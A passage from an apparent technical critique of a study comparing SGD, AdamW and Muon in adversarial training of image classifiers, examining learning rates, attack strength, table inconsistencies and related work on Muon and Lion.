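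SGD also scored 1.7 points lower on the wide network than on PreActResNet-18. Pang and colleagues, by contrast, found that moving from a ResNet-18 to WRN-34-10 improved SGD's result by 3.7 points. A worse result on the larger network suggests that the settings were unsuitable.

The learning rate is the most likely cause. Yan and colleagues list an initial rate of 1.0 for all the convolutional networks, with no separate values for each optimizer and no description of a search. A rate of 1.0 is ten times the usual one for SGD with momentum. Rice and colleagues had found that even a starting rate of 0.5 lowered the robust accuracy of a PreActResNet-18 by more than four points.

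The same rate would not work for AdamW, because the first step would change every weight by about 1. In the largest layers of PreActResNet-18, that step alone would produce a spectral norm of at least 68, higher than any Yan and colleagues measured. They do not report AdamW's rate, but it was almost certainly lower.

Weight decay again differs between the optimizers. If SGD and Muon both used the listed learning rate of 1.0, Muon's decay shrank the weights by 0.05% per step, the same as in the successful SGD recipe of Pang and colleagues. Momentum would have made SGD's weights shrink ten times as fast, by 0.5% per step. On the transformers, where the listed learning rate is 0.001, decay would have shrunk Muon's weights by less than 1% over the whole run.

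The transformer results are low for every optimizer. Mo and colleagues, who started from pre-trained weights, reached 49.1% with SGD and 46.8% with AdamW on ViT-B under AutoAttack, compared with 31.0% and 12.1% here after ℓ∞ training. AdamW therefore does not always perform this poorly in adversarial training on transformers. Its low result here may reflect how sensitive it is to its settings, and Muon seems less sensitive.

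Yan and colleagues don't report the number of random seeds or any error bars. The gap between Muon and AdamW on ViT-B is too large to plausibly be due to chance, but Muon's 0.2-point lead over SGD on WRN-34-10 could easily be noise.

### Whether the attacks were strong enough

According to the description of the experiments, the main results come from APGD. A separate table reports AutoAttack results for the three WRN-34-10 networks with ℓ∞ training, one per optimizer, and its figures match the main table to two decimal places. This would mean that AutoAttack's extra attacks did not fool any of the networks on a single additional image out of 10,000, which is very unlikely. Either the main table already contains AutoAttack results or one table's figures were copied from the other.

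A further test with 100 steps of PGD supports the first possibility. Robust accuracy was 46.5% for SGD, 44.6% for AdamW and 49.4% for Muon, between two and three points higher than in the main table, so the main figures must come from a stronger attack than ordinary PGD. The optimizers rank in the same order under both attacks.

At least one other entry is wrong. For SGD on ViT-B after ℓ∞ training, the last checkpoint is listed with a union accuracy of 27.7% but an accuracy of 26.2% under ℓ∞ attack alone. Union accuracy cannot exceed accuracy under any one of the attacks it includes.

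Yan and colleagues also report that Muon's networks resist transfer attacks better, but this advantage mostly reflects higher clean accuracy. They computed perturbations on a PreActResNet-18 with standard training and applied them to the other networks. After ℓ∞ training, the WRN-34-10 networks had 79.8% accuracy under this attack with Muon, 76.4% with SGD and 66.6% with AdamW. The attack lowered each network's accuracy by nearly the same amount, between 3.3 and 3.6 points.

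### Other work on Muon, Lion and robustness

Newhouse and colleagues attacked two small fully connected networks that had about 45% clean accuracy after standard training on CIFAR-10. One used Muon and a method that caps the singular values of the weights, which gave a Lipschitz bound of 15.2. The other used AdamW with weight decay and had a bound of 7,619. Under ℓ2 attacks of increasing size, the Muon network lost accuracy more slowly. The experiment changed the optimizer and the constraint together, so it cannot show how much Muon contributed.

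Their larger comparison covered 1,600 such networks and 800 small transformers. With weight decay alone, Muon reached a lower validation loss than AdamW at the same Lipschitz bound. Combining Muon with explicit limits on the weights therefore looks promising, and a natural next step would be to test it in AT with a much lower spectral ceiling.

Ruan and colleagues give a better example of how to compare optimizers, although they studied corrupted images instead of adversarial attacks. They tried 15 learning rates for each optimizer on a ResNet-18, searched over both learning rate and weight decay on a small transformer, and repeated the selected runs with three seeds. On ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other common corruptions to photographs, Muon had the highest average accuracy with both networks. On the ResNet-18, though, SGD was slightly better for blur and for digital corruptions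 such as compression.

Ruan and colleagues link the result to larger margins between the correct class and the highest-scoring wrong class. In the transformer's last layer, the average margin was 3.29 with Muon, 3.13 with AdamW and 2.74 with SGD. They did not test whether sensitivity to input changes grew along with the margin, which would cancel the benefit.

Lion, an optimizer that Google researchers found by automated search, updates each weight by the sign of a momentum average. According to *Convergence Analysis of the Lion Optimizer in Centralized and Distributed Settings* (2025), earlier theory shows that Lion effectively minimizes the loss while keeping every weight no larger than 1/λ in size. Its updates are closer to sign descent than AdamW's, so Lion would give a cleaner test of the ℓ1 prediction. There seem to be no results yet for Lion in adversarial training.
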